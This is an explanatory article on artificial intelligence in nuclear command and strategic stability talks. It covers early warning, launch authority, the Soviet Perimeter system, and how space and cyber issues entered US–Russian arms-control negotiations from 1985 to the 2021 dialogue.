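# Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Arms Control and Strategic Stability Dialogues

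## Strategic stability and the place of AI in nuclear command

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and for decades some of them have held talks on limiting those weapons and lowering the chance that a crisis ends in their use. Artificial intelligence (AI) entered these talks in the early 2020s, mostly through public statements by governments that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France made such a statement together in 2022, as did the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, in November 2024. Some diplomats and scholars see these pledges as a way into broader cooperation on AI, while others see them as tying AI to talks that are going badly. Both views rely on claims about what keeps nuclear rivals from war and where AI could be used in nuclear command.

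### Crisis stability and arms-race stability

The talks aim at strategic stability. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), defines this as the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first (crisis stability) or to build up a nuclear force (arms-race stability). Some governments use the term more broadly.

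Crisis stability means that neither of two rivals gains by firing first in a crisis. This is the case when each keeps missile submarines at sea that the other cannot find, because the submarines would survive an attack and retaliate. Strategists call this ability a second-strike capability. If one side learns to track the other's submarines, the other may fear losing them and fire while it still can. Knowing this, the first side also has a reason to fire early.

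Arms-race stability can fail in peacetime. Pakistan has worked on fitting several warheads to a single medium-range missile, and Su and colleagues report that it did so partly because India is using AI to improve its missile defences.

AI bears on both kinds of stability through surveillance. Software that combines data from drones, satellites and underwater sensors might locate submarines or mobile missile launchers that now survive by hiding. In a 2024 paper for the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, cited by Su and colleagues, Christenson used that prospect to argue for American road-mobile missiles, which would be an arms-race response to a capability that nobody has yet shown. According to SIPRI's *The Impact of AI on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019), sceptics hold that few of the sensors on undersea drones can detect a deeply submerged submarine, that their range is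 short and that the patrol areas are vast. Those limits come mostly from physics and power supply, so advances in AI software since 2019 do not by themselves remove them.

### From sensor to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, people, procedures and links through which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and transmits orders. The American NC3 system is the best documented. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate that it includes 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

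All of this has to happen within minutes. A long-range missile from Russia takes around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. To launch before the attack damages American forces or the command system, the United States has to complete every step in that time, and some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes of it. Strategists use the term "launch on warning" for launching before the incoming warheads explode. Russia's deadline seems similar. When a rocket set off a false alarm in the 1990s, under President Boris Yeltsin, the Russians recognised their mistake after about eight minutes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* puts this at perhaps two minutes before the deadline for a decision. Neighbouring countries have even less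 time. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said that during the fighting of May 2025, his country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming Indian cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead.

But leaders face such a short deadline in only one scenario, a sudden attack on forces that cannot survive it. A president with surviving submarines can wait to respond, and Shanahan points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that in other crises leaders may have days or weeks.

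*Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems* (Saltini, 2025) traces rule-based software in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) to the Cold War, when it helped with the logistics of launch orders and with missile guidance. Machine learning is a newer kind of automation, in which software learns patterns from data instead of following a programmer's rules. People often cannot trace how its most advanced forms get from input to output.

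For early warning, the United States uses infrared satellites to detect missile launches and ground radars to track the missiles. Machine learning could recognise launches faster, or spot launch preparations in satellite images. Reports of actual use mostly concern China. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, lists radars and early-warning platforms among the Chinese systems with AI functions. The survey draws heavily on technical journals, media and industry reports because Beijing publishes little. Four months earlier, a SIPRI report that Saalman co-wrote with Su and colleagues found that AI was not yet directly associated with China's early-warning build-up. AI use in China's early-warning systems is therefore plausible but some way from established.

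Before alerting the president to a possible attack, American officers look for agreement between two sources that rely on different physics, such as radar and infrared. AI could merge the data and resolve conflicts between signals. The usual argument for caution is the record of false alarms. In November 1979, someone at the North American air defence command, NORAD, loaded an exercise tape by mistake, and the computers showed an incoming attack. In June 1980, officers telephoned the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report 220 Soviet missiles, called back to say 2,200, then called a third time to say it was a false alarm, which was caused by the failure of a computer chip worth less than a dollar. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistook reflections off clouds for five American missiles. The watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, disbelieved the warning because he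 reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a June 2025 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, argues that an AI merging the sensor data would almost certainly have read the 1979 tape as a real attack, because a realistic exercise tape contains the same data a real attack would produce. That holds if the tape replaces every feed, but NORAD's operators caught the error by checking their radars separately, and software with the same access might have caught it too. The lack of training data is a harder problem, because there have been no nuclear missile attacks to learn from and developers would have to use simulated ones.

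Soviet designers trusted the warning algorithm more than its operators, the opposite of the lesson most people draw from the Petrov incident. They had planned a visual channel through which an operator could help evaluate the satellite warnings, but they later removed it. According to Ryabikhin (2019) in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, they reasoned that highly qualified professionals write and test the algorithm, while an operator has less training and is subject to moods.

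**Advice.** If the attack warning appears genuine, the president joins an emergency conference with the defence secretary and senior commanders, who describe the attack and the options. AI could rank those options or draft new ones. General Anthony Cotton, as head of US Strategic Command, told senators in March 2025 that the command would use AI to speed up decision-making while keeping it subordinate to human authority. This statement of intent does not identify a working system. Shanahan, a US Air Force general, worries more that AI could influence the president indirectly. A language model might summarise intelligence for a conventional purpose, the summary might shape a broader assessment, and the assessment might reach the president without anyone in the conference knowing that AI had contributed to it.

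The American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone's agreement. He proves his identity by reading codes to the Pentagon from a card he carries at all times. In Russia, the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a briefcase terminal, and missile command posts receive permission to launch only when codes arrive from at least two of them. No state is on record as using AI to make the launch decision or authenticate the order, and the *Texas National Security Review* article finds no serious proposal to let a computer make the decision. In its defence act for 2025, the US Congress adopted a policy statement that AI should not compromise the validation of messages from command authorities, or the principle that carrying out a launch order requires positive human action.

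**Transmission and execution.** Orders travel through hardened satellites and, for submarines, relay aircraft. Machine learning could help protect these links against hacking and jamming, the only use at this stage for which specific recent American work has been identified. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) mention NC3 cybersecurity as an area where the Pentagon is still incorporating AI, although they judge that nuclear uses are "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Ballistic missiles have always steered themselves once crews launch them, and AI could make them more precise or harder to jam; Saalman lists China's DF-26 missile and hypersonic glide vehicles as examples. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone whose readiness is disputed, would have to operate autonomously because nobody can steer it by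 remote control at depth.

How much AI is in the nuclear command chain today depends on what one counts. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was "no evidence" of any nuclear state intending to integrate AI directly into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Nine months later, Scharre and Depp described AI going into the system's cyber defences. These accounts are consistent only if guarding the network does not count as direct integration. Outsiders know very little about any country's use of AI in the functions closest to the decision to use nuclear weapons.

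### In, on and out of the loop

Specialists use three phrases for the human role in an automated command system. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a person stops it. With humans out of the loop, it acts with no chance for anyone to intervene. American nuclear launch has a human in the loop, since no order goes out until the president gives one. A system that sent the order at the end of a five-minute countdown unless an officer cancelled it would have a human on the loop.

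Phrases such as "human in the loop" specify who has to act, but not what that person knows. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* gives the example of software that handles everything from the satellite data to a confident recommendation, which the leader then accepts or rejects. There is a human in the loop, but that human knows only what the software supplied. Automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when they should question it, would weaken the check further, especially if the leader had only eight minutes left to decide.

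### Perimeter

The historical case of partial automation is the Soviet system usually called Perimeter or Dead Hand. In SIPRI's account, Perimeter was strictly a set of rockets for broadcasting launch orders, and Dead Hand was the larger system that could use them. Leaders first had to switch the system on with a preliminary command. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors then monitored Soviet territory for nuclear explosions. If they detected one, the system tested whether its links to the leadership still worked. If the links had failed, launch authority passed immediately to the few officers on duty in a deep bunker. They could fire the rockets, which would radio the launch order to silos, submarines and bombers.

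Much about Perimeter remains uncertain. Accounts date its introduction to 1985 or 1986. Some experts doubt that Moscow ever fully deployed it, though the commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that it existed and was on duty. Ryabikhin also cites, as unconfirmed, a report that its central component runs on AI software.

By the definitions above, Perimeter kept a human in the loop, because officers had to act before anything could launch. But they would have been junior officers following a well-drilled checklist, with permission already given from the top, so their approval was a weak safeguard. Yet the Soviet Union built Perimeter to improve stability, since a leader who trusts that retaliation will follow even if he is killed has less reason to launch on an ambiguous warning. The United States had similar broadcasting rockets but never tied them to automatic triggers because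 it feared an accident.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) argues that the less a state trusts its second-strike forces, the more likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI. States may also have an offensive motive for automating launch. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) presented more than 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 citizens with a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia and threatens a nuclear strike if NATO intervenes. When an automated system backed the threat, the public were over 13 percentage points more likely to believe it, and the parliamentarians were nine points more likely to favour backing down. The parliamentarians did not, on average, find the automated threat more believable, so it is unclear why they were more willing to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz still expect most leaders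 to refuse to automate launch.

### The forums and the dispute

Governments can discuss these matters in several kinds of forum. Arms control, which limits weapons or their use by agreement, is traditionally pursued through treaty negotiations. One example was New START, the US–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear forces, which expired in February 2026. Bilateral stability dialogues are looser official talks about doctrines, forces and fears. They suit risk reduction, which lowers the chance of accidental or mistaken war without changing arsenals, through hotlines, notices of missile tests and shared rules. In the P5 process, the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises as nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) consult regularly under a rotating coordinator. The NPT Review Conference, normally held every five years, gathers all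 the treaty's parties, most of them without nuclear weapons, to seek an outcome document by consensus. All of these are official talks between governments, known as Track 1. In Track 2, experts meet unofficially, often with governments informed, and Track 1.5 mixes the two.

One argument for including AI in strategic stability talks is that nuclear risk offers the best way into wider cooperation on AI. Rivals who agree on little else share an interest in avoiding accidental war, and nuclear diplomacy already has tools they could use. The Finnish Institute of International Affairs' *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* argues for applying such tools to AI safety generally. Scharre and Depp call China's 2024 agreement with the United States a "valuable first step", and Schwartz and Horowitz want a multilateral ban on automated launch.

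The other claim is that issue linkage, which ties progress on one subject to progress on another, burdens AI diplomacy with nuclear disputes, so that AI talks linked to nuclear talks will stop whenever the nuclear talks do. Its supporters can point to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), which records that American proposals for P5 working groups and launch notifications had not won consensus by May 2026. They can add that satellites can photograph missile silos, whereas inspectors would struggle to establish what a piece of software is for. A pledge about the launch decision may also be too narrow. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) holds that existing initiatives do not adequately guard against the risks of escalation and arms racing from military AI.

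## How outer space and cyber operations entered nuclear talks, 1985–2020

Nuclear powers had twice brought a new technology into their talks before AI came up, and both cases are relevant to the dispute over issue linkage. In the 1980s the Soviet Union refused to cut its missiles unless the United States accepted limits on defences in space, and the talks stalled until Moscow gave up the condition. In 2013 the United States and Russia began using a nuclear message line for notices about cyber incidents, and neither country made a nuclear agreement depend on it.

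### The three baskets of 1985

Missile defence matters in nuclear talks because even a weak defence might stop the few missiles that survive a first strike. A government that fears this has a reason to build more missiles. Washington and Moscow therefore bargained over both defences and offensive weapons from the late 1960s. Nazarkin (2021), in *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty*, recalls that the Americans at first wanted mainly to limit defences and the Soviets mainly to limit offensive weapons. In 1972 they agreed to the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and an interim agreement on offensive weapons. Linking the two issues worked that time because each government could get what it wanted in exchange for something it was ready to give.

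By the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union had swapped positions on missile defence. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on shooting down missiles, partly with lasers and other devices in orbit. That autumn Soviet negotiators walked out of the nuclear talks in Geneva. The two foreign ministers, George Shultz and Andrei Gromyko, did not agree on new talks until January 1985.

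Reagan had sent Shultz to that meeting with orders to protect SDI and to keep long-range and intermediate-range missiles separate in substance, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the instructions. Gromyko wanted three forums that formed a single whole. In a memorandum held by the Reagan Library, Shultz accepted that the issues were interrelated and that the two governments could consider them together. In the published joint statement, the governments went further and agreed that the issues would be "considered and resolved in their interrelationship". Moscow could then cite this wording whenever it held back one agreement for the sake of another.

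The Nuclear and Space Talks opened on 12 March 1985 with separate groups for strategic weapons, intermediate-range missiles, and defence and space. Nobody had settled what the space talks would cover. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that by getting the term "space arms" into the statement, the Soviets had also brought in anti-satellite weapons, which need not be related to missile defence.

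### Reykjavik

On 11 October 1986 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, met Reagan in Reykjavik and offered him a package, described in the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the summit. Both countries would halve their strategic weapons and remove their longer-range intermediate missiles from Europe, and Moscow would limit those it kept in Asia. Both countries would also adhere to the ABM Treaty for ten years and confine work on space-based defences to laboratories during that time.

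Over two days at Reykjavik, Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing on the weapons. The National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks*, the Russian record, shows them briefly discussing, with apparent seriousness, the elimination of every nuclear weapon within ten years. They then returned to the issue of laboratories. Reagan's final text promised ten years of compliance with the ABM Treaty while allowing the research, development and testing it permitted. Gorbachev asked whether he had left out any mention of laboratories on purpose, and Reagan said he had. The two governments read the treaty differently, so a promise to obey it did not resolve their dispute. Gorbachev believed he was protecting the treaty, but Shultz told reporters afterwards that the Soviets had tried to change it, as the Los Angeles Times' *Split at Talks Reflects Dispute Over Meaning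 of 1972 ABM Pact* reported.

The transcript shows that Reagan and Gorbachev disagreed about tests in space, although Reagan complained that they were losing a historic agreement over one word, "laboratory". Near the end Gorbachev stopped insisting on the word and offered to sign within two minutes if Reagan would ban tests in space, but Reagan did not take the offer. On 30 October the Soviet leadership discussed a position that would allow tests in the air and at sites on the ground, but still none in space. The National Security Archive (2006), a research group that publishes declassified documents, concludes from this that Gorbachev had by then largely accepted Reagan's formula. That seems too strong, since the two men had been arguing about tests in space. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov later suggested to the American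 negotiator Paul Nitze that they set a numerical boundary below which research would be unrestricted. A numerical limit would have been clearer than "laboratory", but the two governments would still have disagreed about whether SDI should go ahead.

Some American officials thought the linkage had been useful. Two members of Reagan's National Security Council staff wrote just after the summit that SDI had brought the Soviets back to the table and got them talking about deep cuts. SDI plausibly explains the Soviet return to Geneva in 1985, when Moscow badly wanted space on the agenda, but it is a weaker explanation for the cuts. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, trace the Soviet proposals to General Staff officers who began drafting them in spring 1985. Over the previous decade, military planners had come to see nuclear war in Europe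 as unwinnable. Gorbachev also wanted relief from the cost of the arms race, so he had reasons to cut that did not depend on SDI.

### Untying the package

At Reykjavik, Moscow had insisted that the whole package be accepted or rejected together. Washington saw this as a retreat, because the leaders had agreed in 1985 to work towards an interim deal on intermediate-range missiles. In the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, issued in early 1987, Reagan complained that the package had "as its focus killing the US Strategic Defense Initiative". According to the records of the National Security Archive (2019), American visitors to Moscow, including Henry Kissinger, advised that progress would require negotiating the issues separately.

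Gorbachev's adviser Alexander Yakovlev wrote to him on 25 February 1987 that if he hoped for a strategic arms treaty while Reagan was in office, he had to sign a separate agreement on intermediate-range missiles as soon as possible. The argument persuaded Gorbachev. The Politburo approved the proposal the next day, and he announced it on 28 February. His fear of SDI had also faded, partly because Soviet scientists doubted that it could work. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December.

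The treaty required more than untying the package. In April Gorbachev agreed to include the SS-23, a new missile that the Soviets had tested only to 400 kilometres, although the treaty's lower limit was 500. The Soviet Union would have to destroy 239 of them. According to Savranskaya and Blanton, he kept his chief of staff, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, out of the room while he made the concession. West Germany had to give up its own Pershing missiles, and NATO ministers had to approve the plan. But none of this could have led to a treaty while Moscow was holding out for limits on SDI.

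The strategic talks, meant to produce the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), stayed tied to missile defence for another two and a half years. Moscow wanted a binding promise not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years, while Washington would accept at most seven, and they disagreed about what would happen afterwards. At their Washington summit in December 1987, the leaders left these disagreements unresolved and agreed on a sentence about "a specified period". Nazarkin calls this a lipstick compromise because each side continued to interpret the sentence in its own way. The group on defence and space kept meeting, with about 20 Americans and three Soviets, and by Nazarkin's account the record of each meeting repeated the last.

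In February 1986, Nazarkin had proposed that Moscow drop its demand for a binding promise and simply declare that it would leave START if the United States violated the ABM Treaty. He took over the Soviet delegation in April 1989, and that September, at a meeting in Wyoming, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze adopted the idea. Nazarkin is not a neutral judge of his own proposal, but the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Remove Major Obstacle to Arms Treaty* also described the demand as apparently the biggest single obstacle, and reported that American officials were surprised by how much the Soviets had conceded.

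Richard Burt, the chief American negotiator, warned Secretary of State James Baker against asking the Soviets to agree explicitly that the United States could test weapons in orbit. In *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation*, he called this "reverse linkage" because Washington would then be the one holding up START until Moscow accepted the American reading of the ABM Treaty.

Presidents George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed START on 31 July 1991. It is unclear how much the dispute over SDI delayed the treaty. The negotiators had its outline from Reykjavik, which puts the delay at three years at most, but they also had to settle unrelated disputes about mobile missiles and sea-launched cruise missiles. When the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, Russia did not use the right to withdraw from START that the Soviet Union had declared.

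### The draft treaty on weapons in space

Russia raised the issue of space again in the Conference on Disarmament, a Geneva body of some 65 states that decides by consensus. The issue had already delayed nuclear negotiations there. For several years until 2003, China would not negotiate a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons unless the Conference also negotiated on space arms, which the United States refused to do.

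In February 2008, Russia and China submitted a draft treaty to ban placing weapons in outer space and threatening or using force against objects there. The United States responded with a critical paper, *Analysis of a Draft Treaty on Prevention of the Placement of Weapons* (Conference on Disarmament, 2008). Russia and China later submitted a revised draft, which the Conference circulated in June 2014 (Conference on Disarmament, 2014).

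The draft defined a space weapon by its purpose, as an object produced or converted to damage or disrupt other objects. But a satellite that can approach another to repair it can also ram it, and an observer on the ground cannot see which its owner intends. Reaching Critical Will (2014), a disarmament group, accepted that almost anything in space can serve as a weapon and reported that the United States saw this as the main barrier to a treaty. In slides defending the draft, Liu replied that it would ban behaviour rather than weapons. This answers the objection for the clause on the use of force, but nobody can apply the ban on placing weapons in orbit without knowing what counts as a weapon.

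Liu argued that a treaty can do without verification, as the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and the Biological Weapons Convention do. The Biological Weapons Convention is an unfortunate example. Reagan's 1987 directive accused the Soviet Union of breaching it by keeping an offensive biological weapons programme, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

The United States also objected that the draft left out ground-based weapons (Gandenberger, 2014, *Russia and China table new draft treaty to prevent weapons in space*), a gap that The Space Review's *The 2014 PPWT* also identified. The draft would have barred a state from firing such a weapon at another's satellite but not from continuing to build it. China had destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile in January 2007, so the sponsors were proposing to ban the space-based interceptors that the United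 States might want while keeping a kind of weapon that China already had. The Americans did not want to rule out interceptors in orbit. Better drafting could have closed the gap but probably would not have resolved the underlying disagreement. SpaceWar reported that by August 2018 the American ambassador, Robert Wood, was calling the text "extremely flawed" and beyond repair, while the Russian delegate suggested that American criticism was a distraction from plans for a Space Force.

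American and Russian officials discussed space directly in July 2020, at a space security exchange in Vienna alongside their wider dialogue on nuclear arms. It was their first such meeting since 2013, and it produced no agreed rules. Less than two weeks earlier, according to the US military, a Russian satellite had released a projectile in orbit as a weapons test, which Moscow denied.

A narrower approach made more progress. In November 2021 Russia destroyed an old satellite with a missile, leaving more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris. The following April the United States pledged not to conduct destructive tests of missiles that fly directly from Earth to hit a satellite. Canada, Japan, Germany, Britain and France were among the countries that made the same pledge before the end of 2022, and in December the UN General Assembly endorsed it by 155 votes to nine, with Russia and China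 voting against. The pledge requires no definition of a space weapon, and a government that breaks it leaves a cloud of debris that other countries' radars can track. States that make the pledge may still keep the missiles, test them against empty points in space, and develop jammers, lasers or satellites that attack other satellites. Of the four countries that had destroyed satellites with such missiles, only the United States had made the pledge by the end of 2022.

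### Cyber notices on a nuclear line

Russia began the diplomacy on cyber operations with a resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted in 1998. From 2004 the UN convened groups of government experts, who failed to agree on a report in 2005, produced reports in 2010, 2013 and 2015, and failed again in 2017. Russia wanted a treaty on "information security", a term that in Russian usage can cover what people publish as well as attacks on networks. The United States wanted governments to apply existing international law and add voluntary norms. The experts' main achievements were to agree in 2013 that international law applies online and in 2015 to list norms of responsible conduct, such as not attacking another country's critical infrastructure in peacetime.

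The bilateral measures were more practical. Obama and Putin (2013), in *Joint Statement by President Barack Obama and President Vladimir V. Putin*, announced on 17 June that their countries would:

- link their computer emergency response teams, so that each could send the other technical information about malicious software that seemed to come from its territory;
- use the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the two governments had set up in 1987, for urgent questions about cyber incidents;
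- open a direct line between the White House and the Kremlin for officials managing a cyber crisis.

The centres were a sensible choice because their staff, at the State Department in Washington and the Ministry of Defence in Moscow, were on duty around the clock and used to exchanging formal messages whatever the state of relations. According to the White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security*, the purpose was to let each government question the other quickly, before a misunderstood incident led to a crisis. The presidents wrote of threats "to or in the use of" information technology, a phrase broad enough to cover both the Russian and the American idea of the problem. They did not define their terms and did not need to, because a government worried by an incident can ask about it without first agreeing on what a cyberattack is.

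They also created a working group under the Bilateral Presidential Commission, which coordinated much of the two governments' cooperation. The American cybersecurity coordinator, Michael Daniel, and a deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council, Nikolay Klimashin, chaired its first meeting in Washington on 21 and 22 November 2013. The group discussed the new channels, crime, defence and norms of state behaviour, and agreed to meet regularly, according to the White House's *Joint Statement on the Inaugural Meeting of the U.S.-Russia Bilateral Presidential Commission* (2013).

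Relations were already deteriorating. The PIR Center's *Cyber Space. A New Battlefield Between the US and Russia* (2023), from a Russian research institute, lists three setbacks: Edward Snowden's arrival in Moscow after he leaked American surveillance secrets, Obama's cancellation of a summit with Putin, and then the crisis over Ukraine and Crimea. The working group held its only reported meeting after the first two, but it did not survive the third. In 2014 Washington pulled out of the commission's next meetings, and RFE/RL reported that the whole commission had come to a standstill. By April the State Department was diverting money from some of the commission's projects to Ukraine, according to Interfax's *U.S. suspends several cooperation projects with Russia, diverts funding to Ukraine* (2014).

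The nuclear centres stayed open, and so did the cyber channel. On 31 October 2016, eight days before the American presidential election, the Obama administration used the channel to warn Moscow against interfering. Voice of America cites a report that the message followed a template designed for crises. According to NBC Philadelphia, the Americans wrote that international law, including the law of armed conflict, applied in cyberspace and that they would hold Russia to it. An official quoted by Lawfare said that using this channel "was part of the messaging". The warning carried more weight because people associated the channel with nuclear danger.

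Russian hackers had been leaking stolen Democratic Party emails for months, so the message came too late to prevent that, and nobody can show whether it deterred anything on election day. It was also an odd use of the channel, because the presidents had set it up to clear up misunderstandings, and by then U.S. officials were confident that they understood what Russia was doing.

In September 2020 Putin offered to revive the high-level cyber dialogue, keep the 2013 channels working and exchange promises not to interfere in elections. The Trump administration did not accept. The two governments next took up cyber and space together in 2021, in a working group of their new strategic stability dialogue.

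### The cases side by side

| Case | Could the parties define it? | Could they observe compliance? | Did they want the same outcome? | Did it delay nuclear talks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence in space, 1985–1991 | They never agreed on which tests the ABM Treaty allowed | Better for tests in orbit than for laboratory work | No | Yes: INF by months, START by three years at most |
| Space weapons treaty, drafts of 2008 and 2014 | Only by an object's purpose | Poorly | No | Not the US–Russian talks, though China's earlier demand for space talks held up a ban on bomb material |
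| Cyber notices, 2013 | They did not try | Each could tell whether the other replied | Yes, on avoiding misunderstandings | No sign of it |
| Anti-satellite test pledges, 2022 | Yes | Yes, from the debris | Among US allies, but not with Russia or China | No |

Negotiators tend to blame definitions and verification, and both were real problems. Reagan's 1987 directive shows roughly what one government could observe of another's defences. The Americans were sure that a large radar near Krasnoyarsk violated the ABM Treaty, and Shevardnadze later admitted that it did. The Americans found the evidence ambiguous on smaller matters, such as whether the Soviets could move or quickly reload their interceptors.

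The parties' aims explain more of the outcomes than clear terms or easy verification do. Gorbachev's last offer at Reykjavik, a ban on tests in space, was clearer and easier to check than a limit to "laboratory" tests, but Reagan still refused it. The pledge on anti-satellite tests is also clear and easy to check, yet Russia and China rejected the UN resolution supporting it. In 2013 the US and Russian presidents agreed on cyber measures without defining or verifying anything, because both wanted to avoid mistaking an incident for an attack. Four cases cannot prove a rule, however, and a shared aim is easier to see after governments have signed an agreement.

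Whether a new subject delayed nuclear talks depended on how firmly a government linked the two. Moscow's demand for a binding promise blocked START, but its later declaration of a right to withdraw served the same purpose without blocking the treaty. The demand also failed to win the limits on SDI that the Soviets had sought since 1985, which the United States never accepted. Congress repeatedly cut the programme's budget, and by 1989 the Bush administration had reduced its goal from Reagan's shield over the whole country to a system against accidental launches.

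## The US–Russia working groups of 2021 and their suspension

In 2021 the United States and Russia began a dialogue that covered space, cyber operations and AI as well as nuclear weapons. The delegations touched on AI at their first meeting, in July. Seven months later Russia invaded Ukraine, and the United States stopped the talks. By then the two governments had agreed to form two working groups, one of which could have dealt with AI, but there is no public record of either group meeting.

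### The Geneva summit and the two groups

When Joe Biden became president in January 2021, New START had 16 days left. The treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. Donald Trump's administration had held stability talks with Moscow since 2017. In 2020 the two governments had set up working groups on warheads and doctrine, on verification and on space, but they had not agreed to extend the treaty. Biden and Vladimir Putin extended it two days before it expired. The extension was for five years, the longest the treaty allowed, so any limits after February 2026 would need a new agreement.

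Presidents Biden and Putin met in Geneva on 16 June 2021 and promised an "integrated" Strategic Stability Dialogue to prepare for arms control and risk reduction. Their three-paragraph statement, published by the White House as *U.S.-Russia Presidential Joint Statement on Strategic Stability* (2021), names no technology. Biden told reporters afterwards that he wanted a way to control new weapons that "reduce the times of response" and make accidental war more likely. He did not name the weapons, and his description fits hypersonic missiles at least as well as AI.

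Russia wanted the broader agenda. According to *U.S., Russia Agree to Strategic Stability Dialogue* (Reif and Bugos, 2021), Russian foreign minister Sergey Lavrov said before the summit that the two countries had to discuss anything that affects strategic stability. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, left open whether the talks would cover space or cyber issues.

Deputy Secretary of State Wendy Sherman and Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov led the delegations, which met in Geneva on 28 July and 30 September. At the second meeting they created a Working Group on Principles and Objectives for Future Arms Control and a Working Group on Capabilities and Actions with Strategic Effects. The groups were to meet before the full delegations met again.

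Neither government published an agenda for the groups. Ryabkov gave the clearest description in TASS's *Russia, US agree to set up two working groups on strategic stability*. He said one group would deal with "concepts and theories" and the other with what each country had and did in practice. In *U.S., Russia Establish Strategic Stability Groups*, Bugos (2021) expected the first group to outline what could follow New START, and thought the second might take up hypersonic weapons, other long-range conventional missiles and tactical nuclear weapons.

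### What each government wanted

Ryabkov said Russia wanted a new "security equation" covering every weapon that affects strategic stability, nuclear or non-nuclear, offensive or defensive. An accurate conventional missile that can destroy a silo threatens the silo's owner much as a nuclear missile does, and Moscow still feared American missile defences, as it had in the 1980s. A treaty that counts only nuclear warheads and their launchers leaves out both dangers. According to Romashkina (2022), in *Impact of ICT on the Level of Strategic Stability*, an analysis from a Moscow research institute, Russian officials also wanted the equation to include outer space and cybersecurity.

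Russia also asked that neither country deploy the ground-launched missiles banned by the INF Treaty, which ended when the United States withdrew in 2019, and that Britain and France join later talks. Ryabkov pointed to Britain's recent decision to raise its warhead ceiling to 260.

The American list was narrower and almost entirely nuclear. Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control, set it out on 6 September. The United States wanted to keep New START's limits after 2026 and extend them to new kinds of intercontinental weapon. It also wanted arms control to cover every warhead, including the shorter-range "non-strategic" ones that no treaty had limited. American officials put Russia's stock of these at 1,000 to 2,000, as Saalman notes in *Bilateral and multilateral nuclear arms control*. Jenkins had a domestic reason to insist on including non-strategic warheads. A treaty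 needs the approval of two-thirds of the US Senate, which had made clear that it expected progress on them, according to Tomero (2021) in *US-Russia Strategic Stability Dialogue*.

The two governments disagreed over missile defence and tactical nuclear weapons. Russia raised missile defence in July, and the United States gave its usual answer that the systems were meant to defend against Iran and North Korea. Russia would not discuss its tactical weapons until the United States had withdrawn its own from Europe. The Associated Press' *US, Russia hold ‘professional’ arms talks despite tensions* reported that some experts thought the two sides could trade limits on missile defences for limits on tactical warheads. But neither government had shown that it was ready for such an exchange, though both had been in 1972.

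Neither government listed AI among its priorities. On the day Jenkins spoke, NATO's secretary-general, Jens Stoltenberg, named AI and autonomous platforms among the technologies that the alliance wanted arms control to cover (Arms Control Association, 2021), but NATO was not part of the dialogue.

### Whether the delegations discussed AI

The best evidence that the two sides discussed AI is a briefing by a senior State Department official who took part in the July meeting and spoke anonymously. Citing the briefing, the Associated Press reported that the agenda "delved into" the use of space and AI, as well as cyber matters. Reif and Bugos, in *U.S., Russia Expected to Continue Stability Talks* (2021), wrote that the two sides "touched on" the strategic implications of AI. "Touched on" seems the safer wording for a first meeting that also had to cover arms control, missile defence and China.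 The Russian foreign ministry's statement that day referred only to strategic stability, arms control and reducing risks.

Nobody has disclosed what the delegations said about AI. They may have discussed launch decisions, intelligence analysis or autonomous weapons. One news report, *U.S., Russia hold nuclear talks in Geneva after summit push*, mentioned "artificial intelligence-controlled weapons", but this was the reporter's own example of what an American official had called "new emerging technologies".

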